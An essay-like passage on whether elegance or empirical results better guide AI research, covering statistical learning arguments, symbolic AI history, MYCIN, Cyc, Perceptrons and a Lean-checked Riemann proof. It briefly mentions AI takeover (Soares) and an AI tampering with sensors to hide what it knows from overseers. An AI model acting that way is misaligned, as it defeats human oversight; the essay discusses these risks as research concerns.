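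Recht also gives a reason there to be careful about trusting results. Practitioners adjust the design of a network until the usual training procedure can fit it. A procedure that reduces training error faster may then do worse on new data because nobody adjusted the network to suit it. Comparisons between an established method and a new one therefore partly reflect the years of adjustment behind the established one. This can hide the merits of an unfamiliar idea, whether it is elegant or ugly.

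The machine learning researcher Ferenc Huszár thought LeCun had argued against things Rahimi never said, though in *Alchemy, Rigour and Engineering* (2017) he also credited LeCun with good points about what tricks, evidence and theory each contribute to engineering. Huszár himself worried about the quality of the evidence. In a passage quoted in *Ways of knowing in computer science and statistics* (2018), he compares getting a deep learning method to work on a dataset to a statistical test, but a weak one, because researchers adjust settings by hand, run many experiments and report the best. If each of 20 worthless changes has an independent 5 per cent chance of looking like an improvement, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 64 per cent. The description-length theorem handles the same problem by dividing the allowed probability of error among the hypotheses,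 but here nobody records how many ideas researchers have tried.

More statistical formality is not necessarily the solution. In *Standard error of what now*, Recht (2025) mocks the growing number of statistical questions on a checklist for authors, and calls the algorithmic culture the more successful of Breiman's two cultures. He accepts that it is sensible to ask whether a result changes when the random starting point does. The experiments he and Rahimi wanted would help more with Huszár's problem. In 2018 Rahimi and several colleagues proposed removing the parts of a new algorithm one at a time to see which matter. Live Science describes this procedure along with basic sanity tests on the output.

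Results cannot replace theory altogether. Andrews (2025), in *The Immortal Science of ML*, argues that machine learning needs theoretical or conceptual resources before it can draw any inference from data. The no-free-lunch theorems support this view. Sutton, Breiman and LeCun can accept it and still disagree with Vapnik about what to do when a respected theory conflicts with a good measurement.

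### Where results run out

If the results-first view is right, working methods will usually appear before their explanations and outlast explanations that turn out to be wrong. Hand-built knowledge will also lead early and fall behind as computation grows, and researchers who insist on guarantees will overlook methods that already work. In alignment, techniques developed by trial on real models will in that case give better protection than techniques derived from the mathematics of ideal agents. There would be a good case against the view if methods derived from theory often won before anyone had tuned them, or if the methods with the best test scores regularly failed outside the tests.

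Trusting results over theory is less helpful for choosing what to work on. LeCun's complaint is that researchers ignored evidence they already had about neural networks, so it concerns what to accept once results are in. Research taste is needed before then. Sutton's essay advises researchers at that stage to prefer methods that keep improving as computation grows. But search and learning also need a measure of success, such as the score in a game, and many problems don't have one.

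Results are also a weak guide to conditions nobody has observed. David Cox raised this objection in another comment printed with Breiman's 2001 paper. Statisticians often have to predict effects that their data address only indirectly, such as how a cut in medical X-rays would change cancer rates, and Cox thought such predictions become very tentative without some understanding of the underlying process. *Theory vs data in statistics too* (2017), a post on the economics blog Noahpinion, suggests a sensible compromise. It recommends using a theory that has proved itself in many cases. Where people don't yet know which theory applies, it says simpler data-led methods can help them find it and make decent decisions in the meantime.

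The compromise works for steam engines. A burst boiler could kill people nearby, but other engineers survived to build a stronger one. Soares's argument about the dictator is that an AI capable of taking control may leave no one able to try again. No theory of such a system has yet worked in many cases, and the data that would have to replace one may be too dangerous to collect.

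## The case for elegance as a reason to try, not to believe

Vapnik and Sutton disagree about which ideas deserve trust, but researchers have to choose what to work on long before they know whether to trust it. A third view separates these decisions and lets elegance influence only the choice of what to work on. King (2025), in *Experiment and the Pursuit of Ugly Models*, traces the distinction to the philosopher Larry Laudan, who in 1977 separated pursuing a theory, which means working on it, from accepting it, which means believing it or relying on it.

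Researchers need different criteria for pursuing an idea than for accepting it. A new idea has nearly always had less testing and development than its established rivals, so it would lose to them if researchers judged both by the standards for acceptance. When deciding what to pursue, they can instead ask whether an idea could solve a problem that nothing else solves and how easily someone could test it. They can also pursue several ideas at once. *Rationally warranted promise* (2025) points out that rival theories can coexist while scientists explore them, but that the rivalry becomes a problem once someone has to name the best account.

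Suppose an idea has one chance in twenty of being right, would take a month to test and would save a field five years if it worked. The expected saving is three months, so the idea is worth trying even though it is probably wrong. The philosopher Rune Nyrup has built a formal model of pursuit along these lines, though King objects that in real cases nobody knows the numbers. *The Virtues of Pursuit-Worthy Speculation* (2023) applies similar reasoning to cosmic inflation, the hypothesis that the early universe expanded extremely fast. An attractive explanation may lead to a valuable theory, but scientists lose time and effort if they later abandon it. On this reasoning, elegance can justify working on an idea without making it more likely to be true. For example, a very general idea would be useful in more places if it turned out to be right.

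### The iron rule

The philosopher Michael Strevens thinks science already works roughly this way. In *The War Against Beauty*, a chapter of *The Knowledge Machine*, he describes an "iron rule" that only empirical tests count when scientists argue in journals and conference presentations. In private, they may let beauty persuade them as much as they like.

His main example is Gell-Mann, who in 1961 used a symmetry to sort the known particles into groups. At a conference the next year, Gell-Mann realised that two newly announced particles and seven older ones would fill nine of the ten places in another such group. He predicted the charge, strangeness and mass of the tenth, and an accelerator laboratory found it in 1964. In an informal talk, Gell-Mann called beauty, simplicity and elegance a chief criterion for choosing the correct hypothesis, but he did not appeal to them in his official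 publications on the scheme.

The naturalist William Sharp Macleay had offered an equally symmetrical scheme in 1821. He believed that every group of animals contains five subgroups, each containing five more. When a group seemed to have fewer than five, his followers predicted that someone would discover the rest. Charles Darwin filled more than 80 pages of his notebooks trying to reconcile Macleay's system with evolution. By 1838 the system was losing support, because naturalists had often reached five by moving groups up or down to levels where they did not belong.

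Macleay's followers and Gell-Mann both reasoned from a gap in a symmetrical pattern. Both schemes were beautiful, and only observation showed that one was wrong. This supports using elegance to find hypotheses, but relying on tests to judge them.

Strevens himself thinks beauty often points towards the truth, so he considers a rule that discards it irrational. He also thinks the rule is strategically brilliant, because it forces even lovers of beauty to work on empirical detail. He would rather record how well each style of aesthetic thinking has done in each science. Symmetry might do very well in fundamental physics and be almost worthless for classifying species. His evidence is a handful of chosen cases, which, like LeCun's list of inventions, can't show how often such ideas succeed.

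Machine learning only partly follows the iron rule, because its conferences accept a theorem about an idealized model as a result. Proving a theorem is more than appealing to beauty, but it lets researchers advance an idea in public without testing it on any real system.

### Why taste lags behind

McAllister (1996), in *Beauty & Revolution in Science*, explains scientists' tastes by a process he calls the aesthetic induction. A scientific community, mostly without noticing, gives each aesthetic property a weight proportional to the empirical success of the current and recent theories that had it. If theories that people can visualize have done well lately and theories that lend themselves to mechanical analogies have done badly, scientists will come to find visualizable theories more beautiful and expect the next one to succeed.

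Before scientists can learn by induction which properties accompany success, they must recognise success by other standards, such as agreement with data and correct new predictions. If McAllister is right, taste is a summary of past results, and Weinberg's comparison with the horse trainer is apt.

Taste based on past results changes slowly. Suppose, for simplicity, that researchers judge by the last 20 successful theories, all of which had some property, and that every later success lacks it. Most of the last 20 will have the property until ten new successes have accumulated, and until then taste will mislead researchers. McAllister thinks a scientific revolution happens when taste cannot keep up and the more empirically minded scientists break with it. He counts Kepler's elliptical orbits and quantum theory as revolutions of this kind, but not Copernicus's astronomy or relativity. He finds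 the same lag in architecture, where the first designs to make full use of a new material often strike people as ugly.

McAllister does not guarantee that any aesthetic property goes with success. If one does, scientists should eventually find it through the induction, but he disagrees with Einstein and others who believed they already had. He also holds that every property scientists have admired has failed to appeal to them at some other time. Simplicity and symmetry are a problem for this claim, because they seem to have stayed in favour through most of the history of science. Familiarity might explain part of what he observed, since scientists spend more time with theories that succeed.

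When a familiar kind of elegance stops producing results, a field may do better to try something ugly. King argues that particle physics has reached this point, because its experiments have found no new physics since the Higgs boson in 2012 and a proposed collider of much higher energy might not run until the 2070s. He thinks physicists should pursue ugly models if they are radically new or easy to test. For example, hardly anyone expected gravity to repel antimatter, but CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, was already producing antimatter and the test was simple in principle. Physicists trapped some, opened the top and bottom of the trap and compared how much escaped each way. The result ruled out repulsion as strong as ordinary gravity. By the same reasoning, elegance should matter less in machine learning wherever an idea is easy to try.

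### The leap from training to deployment

Developers can easily run many trials while building a system, but these trials often end just as other people start to depend on it. Bloem-Reddy argued in 2021 that beauty enters machine learning at this step from training to deployment. Developers typically train a system on one dataset, run a few tests and release it, assuming without evidence that it will do as well on whatever data it is given. The theorems that favour simple rules do not support this assumption when the data come from a new source, and the error can then be arbitrarily large.

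To reason properly about the leap from training to deployment, developers need to know what data the system will receive, what it will have to achieve, and how both relate to its training. They usually lack at least one of these, so many designs look equally acceptable. Bloem-Reddy thinks that beauty and other values can help narrow the choice. A developer who builds in a symmetry is betting that it will still hold after release.

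Bloem-Reddy is most hopeful about the kind of beauty that the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota described. Rota thought mathematicians call a theorem beautiful when they mean it is enlightening. A result that shows why a method works would help people judge how the method might behave in new conditions. Bloem-Reddy also adopts Thomas Kuhn's argument that differences in scientists' judgment spread a field's risks, because people with different tastes explore different solutions.

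The leap makes pursuit harder to distinguish from acceptance. Physicists can work on a false theory for years without hurting anyone outside physics, but releasing a system means relying on it. If people rely on elegance where tests are missing, it has influenced acceptance too. Bloem-Reddy suggests adding a separate mechanism that warns when incoming data no longer suit the system, before the system makes a serious error. No reliable general-purpose version existed for most systems in 2021.

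### Two proposals for disciplining the preference

In *Which research results will generalize?*, Grosse (2014) made an early case for small experiments that explain something. Grosse thought that a finding that "algorithm A beats algorithm B" would rarely carry over to a new problem, but that knowledge of the trade-offs between algorithms usually would. In one project, Grosse and a colleague swapped one solver for another on the same convex problem, and performance fell sharply. It took a week to trace the drop to a difference in when the two solvers stopped. If such a small detail matters so much, comparing whole systems built by different people is a poor way to judge the ideas behind them.

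Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position*, proposes a procedure based on a similar concern. A researcher states an idea about how learning works, usually in a simplified setting, and says where it should apply. The researcher then derives a "signature", a pattern that should appear in modern models if the idea is right, and designs an experiment to look for it. The experiment should include a control in which the pattern is not expected.

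One example starts from a theorem that, when a flat boundary can separate two classes, the usual training procedure for a linear model moves towards the boundary with the widest gap on either side. If something similar happens in deep networks, a suitably scaled version of the gap should keep growing after the training error reaches zero. In 2020, Lyu and Li found this pattern in networks trained on two standard image datasets, so a hypothesis drawn from the theorem held for networks that the theorem did not cover.

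Diaz-Rodriguez considers the objection that researchers may unconsciously design such experiments to confirm a favourite story, and replies that explicit predictions and controls can make the experiments at least as rigorous as benchmarks. Their rigour depends on how strictly people apply the procedure, which requires only a coarse pattern and allows exceptions. The examples from published research also predate the proposal, so they show that good work can fit the procedure but not that following it produces better work.

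An idea can pass this test and still be of little use. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, examine three puzzles that have fascinated researchers. In double descent, error on new data falls, rises and falls again as a network grows. In grokking, a network fits its training data perfectly but generalizes only much later. The lottery ticket hypothesis holds that a large untrained network contains a small one that could learn just as well on its own. The papers that introduced these puzzles had been cited 7,272 times in total by June 2025.

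Jeffares and van der Schaar find little sign of the puzzles in practical applications. Standard precautions against overfitting tend to remove double descent, and grokking appears mainly on small artificial datasets. Experiments support the lottery ticket hypothesis, but the original method required training the large network first to find the small one, which defeats the purpose. Jonathan Frankle, who proposed the hypothesis, later said people should no longer treat it as a research area.

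Jeffares and van der Schaar advise judging explanations partly by how useful they are to the wider field. A hypothesis that explains only one curiosity is worth less than a theory that also improves understanding of ordinary networks. Strange cases can be valuable as stress tests for such theories, and work on grokking led researchers to a numerical flaw in a standard component of neural networks and a more stable replacement. But Jeffares and van der Schaar acknowledge that much of the practical value they found was a by-product of the research. Someone who had chosen projects strictly by foreseeable usefulness might have missed it.

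### Compelling insights and productive mistakes

For many alignment problems, no existing model can show whether a solution works. As a heuristic for hard scientific problems like these, the AI researcher Richard Ngo has proposed that anyone who has made an important breakthrough should be able to explain the key insight in an intuitively compelling way. Listeners should easily see that the idea would be a big insight if true, even if they don't believe it solves the problem. Ngo cites Einstein's idea that time is relative as an example, and concedes that Turing machines and early quantum mechanics may be counterexamples.

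Ngo applied the heuristic to about ten ideas behind alignment proposals and doubted that any was powerful enough to solve the hard version of the problem. One was that people can supervise a complex task better by breaking it into parts. Ngo had come to find this less compelling because people already do it whenever they evaluate something, so the real insight would have to be about how to divide the task. Ngo wanted people who make proposals to say explicitly which part is meant to overcome the main difficulty.

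Shimi (2022), in *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*, argues that progress rarely begins with a clearly correct insight. Copernicus's system at first predicted observations less well than Ptolemy's. The mathematician Goro Shimura recalled that his friend Yutaka Taniyama had a gift for making mistakes in the right direction, and a conjecture by the two men later became the route to a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. These examples show that strictly filtering out flawed ideas could have stopped valuable work, but they are all mistakes that turned out well, and Shimi offers no reliable way to recognise a productive mistake in advance.

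Ngo largely welcomed the same objection when it came up under Ngo's proposal, and suggested that the problem might be communication. Ngo's suggestion was that researchers should make clear whether they think they have an insight that could solve alignment or only the best direction they can find. Several participants agreed that a finished breakthrough should have a compelling explanation even if the steps towards it did not. This almost reverses the roles that the third view gives to elegance, because it treats the lack of a compelling explanation as a warning about a claimed solution but doubts that such explanations are a good guide to what to try.

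### Objections from both sides

If the third view is right, elegance led researchers to some ideas that held up, but also to some that looked just as elegant beforehand and failed. Taste should also be least reliable soon after a field changes. The view would be wrong if researchers could judge from elegance which ideas would work so well that tests added little, or if elegant ideas had succeeded no more often than others that took similar effort to try and had similar potential benefits.

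People who trust results can object that pursuit needs evidence too, because it uses up careers and money. The proposed collider would cost about 15 billion Swiss francs, and Hossenfelder's complaint is largely about what physicists chose to pursue. Pursuit can also bias later judgments. Recht observed that neural networks, as an established method, benefit from years of adjustment. An idea that attracts many people early may therefore win comparisons partly because more work has gone into adjusting it. A defender can reply that the evidence required should grow with the investment. Elegance may be enough to justify a month's work by one person, but Bloem-Reddy says it should not be the main justification for the continued efforts of large groups. This reply helps less when the first real test is decades away.

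People who trust theory can object that advice to test ideas is useless where no test is possible. *The Field of AI Alignment* imagines a newcomer called Carol who wants to find out what an AI system knows but does not report. She notices that if the system tampers with the sensors, people may be unable to detect that anything is wrong, in which case they can't improve a method by trying it and seeing where it fails. The essay argues that newcomers tend to drift from such problems to easier ones, and a field that rewarded only testable ideas would encourage this.

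Gell-Mann could wait two years for an accelerator experiment to detect his particle. If Soares is right, developers have no safe way to run a comparable test on a system that might take control. They could refuse to switch it on, which is consistent with the third view, but every other developer would have to refuse too. Or they could look for signs of their theory in weaker systems, as Diaz-Rodriguez recommends, and hope that the stronger system does not differ in a way that matters.

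## Did clean logic predict what would work? Symbolic AI

Symbolic AI, in which people write explicit symbols and rules of inference for a program to follow, dominated the field from the 1950s to the 1980s. Its founders said clearly what they expected from it and why, so it is a good first test of the three views.

### The physical symbol system hypothesis

*Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's Turing Award lecture, published in 1976, defines a physical symbol system as a machine that holds symbols, which are physical patterns, and joins them into expressions. The machine also has processes that create, change, copy and destroy expressions. An expression designates an object if the machine can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in a way that depends on the object. If an expression designates one of the machine's own processes, the machine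 can carry out that process.

They proposed that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". They meant that anything with general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be such a system (necessary), and that people could organise any large enough system of this kind to be as broadly intelligent as a human (sufficient).

Newell and Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis makes few assumptions and applies to every possible mind. They compared it to the germ theory of disease. That theory fits in a sentence and has many exceptions, but doctors learned from it what kind of cause to look for. Newell and Simon did not believe in a single principle of intelligence, and they said that evidence could disprove their hypothesis.

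Logic seemed the obvious language for such a machine. Gottlob Frege, and later Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell, had turned mathematical proof into the manipulation of symbols by exact rules, which a machine could follow without understanding what the symbols meant. In the 1930s Turing, Alonzo Church and Emil Post proposed three different definitions of a mechanical procedure, which turned out to be equivalent. Logic could also express facts about any subject, and its rules never led from true premises to a false conclusion.

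It is hard to say whether the hypothesis held up. Newell and Simon said that a physical symbol system closely resembles a general-purpose computer, and the most capable AI systems are now neural networks that run on such computers. If running on one is enough to satisfy the hypothesis, it held up but gave builders little guidance. But Newell and Simon also said their claim was more specific and concerned how an intelligent machine is organised. A neural network stores most of its knowledge in connection strengths, and nobody wrote that knowledge down as expressions. On this stricter reading, the kind of symbol structures they had in mind don't seem to be necessary.

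### What the Logic Theorist proved

Newell, Simon and Cliff Shaw had completed the Logic Theorist in 1956. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in chapter two of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic. According to *The Logic Theorist and its children*, one of the program's proofs was more elegant than the one in *Principia*. The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* would not publish an article that listed the Logic Theorist as a co-author.

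The Logic Theorist used heuristics, rules of thumb that limit a search without guaranteeing that it will succeed. Its builders had considered procedures that would find every proof automatically, but estimated that these would take thousands of years to prove theorem 2.45. The logician Hao Wang thought they had picked a bad procedure. *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (Wang, 1960) described a better one, which he had programmed at IBM in the summer of 1958.

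Theorem 2.45 states that if "P or Q" is false, then P is false. Wang's program writes premises to the left of an arrow and conclusions to the right, and the line is true if some premise is false or some conclusion is true. It then removes the logical connectives one at a time:

1. not (P or Q) → not P
2. → not P, (P or Q)
3. P → (P or Q)
4. P → P, Q

An expression loses its "not" when it crosses the arrow, which gives the second and third lines. In the last line, P appears on both sides of the arrow, so the line must be true, and therefore the theorem is too. Because every step removes a connective, the procedure always stops with either a proof or a counterexample.

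The Logic Theorist took 12 minutes to prove theorem 2.45, and Wang's program took about 3 seconds. Wang's program proved all 52 theorems in under 5 minutes and spent most of that time reading input and printing. The programs ran on different computers, which may explain some of the difference in speed, but Wang's method explains why his program had no failures.

Wang expected better results than heuristics could give because his method had an elegant property, a provable guarantee. He was right for this small, simple branch of logic. In richer branches, no procedure can settle every question, and Wang accepted that partial strategies would be useful where no efficient procedure exists.

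Another of Wang's programs generated propositions and was meant to keep the interesting theorems. In an hour it tested about 14,000 propositions and stored about 1,000 theorems, but Wang was disappointed because too many of them were trivial. His methods could prove theorems, but his crude tests for triviality were worse than a mathematician at judging which ones were interesting.

### The frame problem

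A robot's surroundings change while it works, unlike the theorems of *Principia*. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the resulting difficulty in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with two rules, one giving an object's colour after someone paints it and the other giving its position after someone moves it. Suppose a robot paints a red object blue, then moves it from the house to the garden. The rules imply that the object is in the garden but not that it is still blue, because they don't rule out that moving an object changes its colour.

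The obvious remedy is to add frame axioms, which state what each action leaves unchanged. With 10 actions and 100 facts that can change, there are 1,000 combinations of an action and a fact. If each action changes two facts, 20 of the combinations describe effects and the other 980 each need a frame axiom. An eleventh action would add 98 more.

People seem to manage with one general rule, that things stay as they are unless something changes them. Classical logic cannot express a rule with an open-ended list of exceptions, because a new premise never cancels an old conclusion. If a robot using classical logic concludes that moving an object preserves its colour, it cannot withdraw that conclusion when it learns that it moved the object into a pot of paint.

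Researchers therefore invented logics in which conclusions can be withdrawn, but these had problems too. In 1987 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott described a case in which someone loads a gun, waits and then shoots a person. A logic that selects the story with the fewest unexplained changes should imply that the person dies. But it also allows a story in which the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait and the person lives, because each story contains one exception to the rule that things stay the same.

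Raymond Reiter published a compact solution in 1991. It uses one statement for each fact: the fact is true after an action if and only if the action makes it true, or it was already true and the action does not make it false. The example above then needs 100 statements instead of nearly 1,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the technical problem as more or less solved.

Reiter's solution still requires someone to know which actions affect which facts. A robot that takes a cup from a cupboard must update the position of the cup and any spoon in it, but not the temperature of the room. Which facts are relevant also depends on the robot's purpose. For example, a robot cleaning the cupboard should notice the shelf it has just exposed. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that rules for recognising the context would need a wider context to interpret them, and so on without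 end.

Even the idea that most things stay the same depends on how people describe the world. The philosopher Jerry Fodor defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is on, so switching off the fridge changes a property of every particle in the universe. Description length has the same weakness, because it depends on the language used for the description.

Because logic is general, people expected a language made for mathematics to suit everyday knowledge too. It could express that knowledge, but only with a great deal of work on details that people never think about.

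### Neats and scruffies

By the 1970s AI researchers called the two sides of a dispute about method "neats" and "scruffies". Neats wanted programs to follow from one formal theory, ideally with proofs that they were correct. Scruffies combined whatever methods worked, hand-coded large amounts of knowledge and tested as they went. The psychologist Robert Abelson introduced the terms to a wider audience in a conference address, *Constraint, Construal, and Cognitive Science* (Abelson, 1981). He credited them to an unnamed colleague, whom Grand Text Auto (2008) identifies as Roger Schank. Abelson asked whether scruffies should become neater or neats scruffier, and he hoped to be a neater scruffy himself, according to a forum post by DonHopkins.

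Marvin Minsky of MIT thought both symbolic AI and its rival, neural networks, had been too neat. Minsky (1990), in *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy*, blamed the rigidity of symbolic programs on too much concern with consistency and provability. He faulted neural network researchers for building in as little structure as possible. He traced both problems to the success of physics, which had taught researchers to explain things with as few assumptions as they could. He recommended biology as a better model, because the brain consists of many specialised systems that evolved over hundreds of millions of years.

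His criticism of logic has held up better than his criticism of networks. He thought that purely numerical networks were inherently poor at reasoning, but networks have since found proofs that mathematicians had sought for generations. He also wanted researchers to combine logic and networks, and some of the strongest results in mathematics now come from that combination.

### MYCIN and the theory that replaced its arithmetic

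MYCIN was one of the scruffies' best results. Edward Shortliffe and colleagues at Stanford built it in the 1970s to recommend antibiotics for serious infections, using several hundred rules they collected from specialists. In one rule, gram-positive staining, a round shape and growth in chains were evidence of strength 0.7 that an organism was a streptococcus. The 0.7 is a certainty factor, a measure the team devised because doctors could not supply all the probabilities that a proper calculation seemed to need. When two rules with factors x and y supported the same conclusion, MYCIN combined them as x + y(1 − x), so 0.7 and 0.4 gave 0.82.

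In 1979, Victor Yu and colleagues reported a blinded evaluation of MYCIN's treatment recommendations for ten patients with meningitis. Eight outside specialists rated them alongside recommendations from five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a junior doctor and a medical student, and the treatment each patient had actually received. The raters did not know that any of these came from a computer. They judged MYCIN's treatments acceptable in 65 per cent of ratings, compared with 42.5 to 62.5 per cent for the five Stanford specialists. Ten cases were too few to show that MYCIN was better than the specialists, but it was evidently about as good. MYCIN never entered routine use, largely for practical reasons, such as the time doctors would have spent typing in answers.

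In 1986 David Heckerman showed what the certainty factors could mean in terms of probability. Let λ be the likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence, which is how many times more often it occurs when the conclusion is true than when it is false. If a supporting factor is defined as 1 − 1/λ, then MYCIN's formula does the same thing as multiplying the likelihood ratios:

x + y(1 − x) = 1 − 1/(λ<sub>1</sub>λ<sub>2</sub>)

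Multiplying is correct only if, once we know whether the conclusion is true, neither piece of evidence makes the other more or less likely. Two symptoms with a common cause often break this condition, and MYCIN would then count nearly the same evidence twice. The ad hoc formula therefore depended on a strong assumption that its inventors had not intended.

Judea Pearl's Bayesian networks, set out in a 1988 book, make such assumptions visible. A researcher draws an arrow to each variable from those that influence it directly, and gives the probability of each value for every combination of those influences. Multiplying the matching probabilities, one for each variable, gives the probability that all the variables take a particular set of values. In general, 30 yes-or-no variables need over a billion probabilities, but 240 are enough if no variable has more than three arrows pointing to it.

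Bayesian networks also handle a kind of reasoning that certainty factors handled badly. If a burglar alarm goes off, a burglary becomes more likely. If the radio then reports an earthquake, which could have set off the alarm, a burglary becomes less likely again, even though the report doesn't mention burglars. This follows from the rules of probability in a Bayesian network, whereas a system like MYCIN would need a special rule for each such case.

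Bayesian networks replaced certainty factors in most research on reasoning under uncertainty, and people have used them for medical diagnosis, genetics and finding faults in equipment. They are elegant because they derive everything from probability theory, and this led Pearl to expect more reliable conclusions from fewer special rules. He was right, although exact calculation can take impossibly long in large networks. But MYCIN, the scruffy system that used certainty factors, came first and worked without the theory. Its developers found that rounding the factors to a much coarser scale seldom changed the treatment it recommended, so most of its success probably came from the specialists' knowledge.

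### Cyc

Douglas Lenat thought that programs like MYCIN failed outside their specialities because they lacked common sense. In 1984 he began Cyc, a project to write common sense down by hand in a formal language based on logic. One fact his team recorded was that people stop buying things after they die. By 2017 Cyc held about 24.5 million assertions and had taken well over 1,000 person-years of work.

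The language was neat, but the team had to make many compromises to keep the system working. They gave up on making the whole collection consistent and divided it into contexts, so that the statement "vampires exist" could be true in a discussion of *Dracula* and nowhere else. General-purpose theorem proving was too slow, so they added more than a thousand specialised reasoning modules.

Cyc found some commercial and government customers, but it never became able to learn most things by reading, as Lenat had hoped. Language models learned much of the same everyday knowledge from text, without anyone writing it out as rules. This fits Sutton's argument that learning outperforms built-in knowledge. It is less clear evidence against elegance, because only the language Cyc's rules were written in was elegant, and Lenat always expected the rules themselves to be vast and untidy.

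### A correct theorem and a wrong guess

Minsky had a part in a better-known misjudgment. In 1969 he and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of the simple neural networks that Novikoff's theorem covers. The best-known example of what a single such unit cannot compute is the "exclusive or", in which a unit with two inputs should switch on if exactly one input is on. The unit adds a weight for each active input, w<sub>1</sub> or w<sub>2</sub>, and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold t. It must switch on for either input alone, so w<sub>1</sub> and w<sub>2</sub> must each exceed t. It must stay off when neither input is on, so t cannot be negative. But then w<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub> exceeds 2t, which is at least t, so the unit wrongly switches on when both inputs are on.

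The book's own theorems are more general and concern a perceptron that weighs the results of many detectors, each covering part of an image. Such a perceptron can tell whether the number of black dots is odd or even, for example, only if at least one detector covers every dot in the image.

These theorems are correct, but a second layer of learned units removes the difficulty. To compute exclusive or, one unit detects whether at least one input is on, another detects whether both are, and the output turns on when the first unit is on and the second is off. Researchers knew this in 1969 but had no good way to train several layers. Minsky and Papert had no general theorem about deeper networks. They offered only "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile", and called confirming or rejecting that judgment an important problem. Many readers treated it as if it had been proved. In 1986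 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that a method called backpropagation could train such networks, and deep learning grew out of that work.

In 1996 the sociologist Mikel Olazaran, who had interviewed many of the people involved, questioned the popular story that the book ended funding for neural networks for more than a decade. He found that leading groups had already failed to train networks with several layers and had moved to other work before the book appeared. He also argued that the story became popular partly because it suited researchers who were reviving the field in the 1980s. The philosopher Istvan Berkeley raised similar doubts in 1997. Minsky's own explanation was that symbolic programs had improved very quickly in the 1960s, while networks needed more computing power than anyone had. He had an interest in playing down the book's influence, but Olazaran's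 evidence supports him on the timing.

The episode is therefore weak evidence that a theorem held back a field, but good evidence that a theorem about one design can make people more confident in a guess about another.

### A proof of 17 million lines

Wang had suggested in 1960 that machines might one day check new mathematics much as programmers debug a program. Lean, a proof assistant first released in 2013, does this. A mathematician writes definitions, theorems and proofs in Lean's language, and a relatively small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules.

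On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI model, and published it as 17 million lines of Lean. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had confirmed that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis, that the code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and that several independent checkers accept the proof. Two of the checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory. Torres (2026) points out in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published the corresponding questions eight days before the proof appeared,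 so nobody chose the criteria to suit it.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that six checkers accepted it. Sernau's group also made a more readable version, about four times as long as the compact one, so the shortest proof is not the clearest. The original length was also a poor measure of how complicated the argument had to be. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge admitted he had made the original proof long partly for fun and that most of it was probably unnecessary.

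The elegant part here is the checker. Rubinstein found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, and the guarantee is the same for an ugly proof as for a beautiful one. A neural network produced the proof, so a machine doesn't have to think in logic, but logic made it possible to trust the proof. The features that made logic awkward for a robot are useful in mathematics, because mathematicians fix their definitions before they start and want a conclusion to stay true whatever anyone learns later.

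Mathematicians are now certain of the result but do not yet understand it. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Rubinstein's draft guide for human readers runs to 265 pages and still relies on 13 assumptions that it does not prove. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and argue that something people cannot understand should not count as a proof. Their objection is about the word "proof", and the hypothesis is true either way, but it does identify work that remains after a proof has been checked. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom McBurnett also quotes, wants his colleagues to put more effort into giving a result "its right proof rather than its first proof", which will take a sense of elegance.

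Programmers use the same method to check software. Lean's website describes how Amazon Web Services checks Cedar, its language for specifying who can access what. Engineers prove security properties of a model of Cedar written in Lean, then run the model and the working code on the same inputs to see whether they agree. They need the second step because the proofs apply only to the model, not to the code that customers rely on.

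## Did provable guarantees predict performance? Kernel methods and neural networks

A guarantee about a program that learns is harder to obtain than one about access rules, because it has to cover unseen data. In the 1990s, the support vector machine, the best-known kernel method, seemed to come with such a guarantee. Many machine learning researchers preferred it to neural networks for more than a decade. *Statistical Learning Theory* (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008), an introduction for newcomers to the theory behind the support vector machine, calls that theory "arguably one of the most beautifully developed branches of artificial intelligence".

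Kernel methods were elegant because researchers could derive them from first principles, prove that training would find the best solution, and prove a limit on the error.

### The widest margin

Suppose a straight line can separate two classes of points. Usually many lines can, and a support vector machine chooses the one that stays as far as possible from the nearest points on both sides. That distance is the margin. To find the line, write the boundary as w·x + b = 0, where x is the list of an example's features, w is a list of weights, and w·x is the sum of each feature times its weight. Each example has a label y, which is 1 or −1. We can scale w and b so that w·x + b equals 1 at the nearest points on one side and −1 at the nearest points on the other. The margin is then 1/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w, so the shortest w gives the widest margin:

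minimize ‖w‖² subject to y<sub>i</sub>(w·x<sub>i</sub> + b) ≥ 1 for every training example

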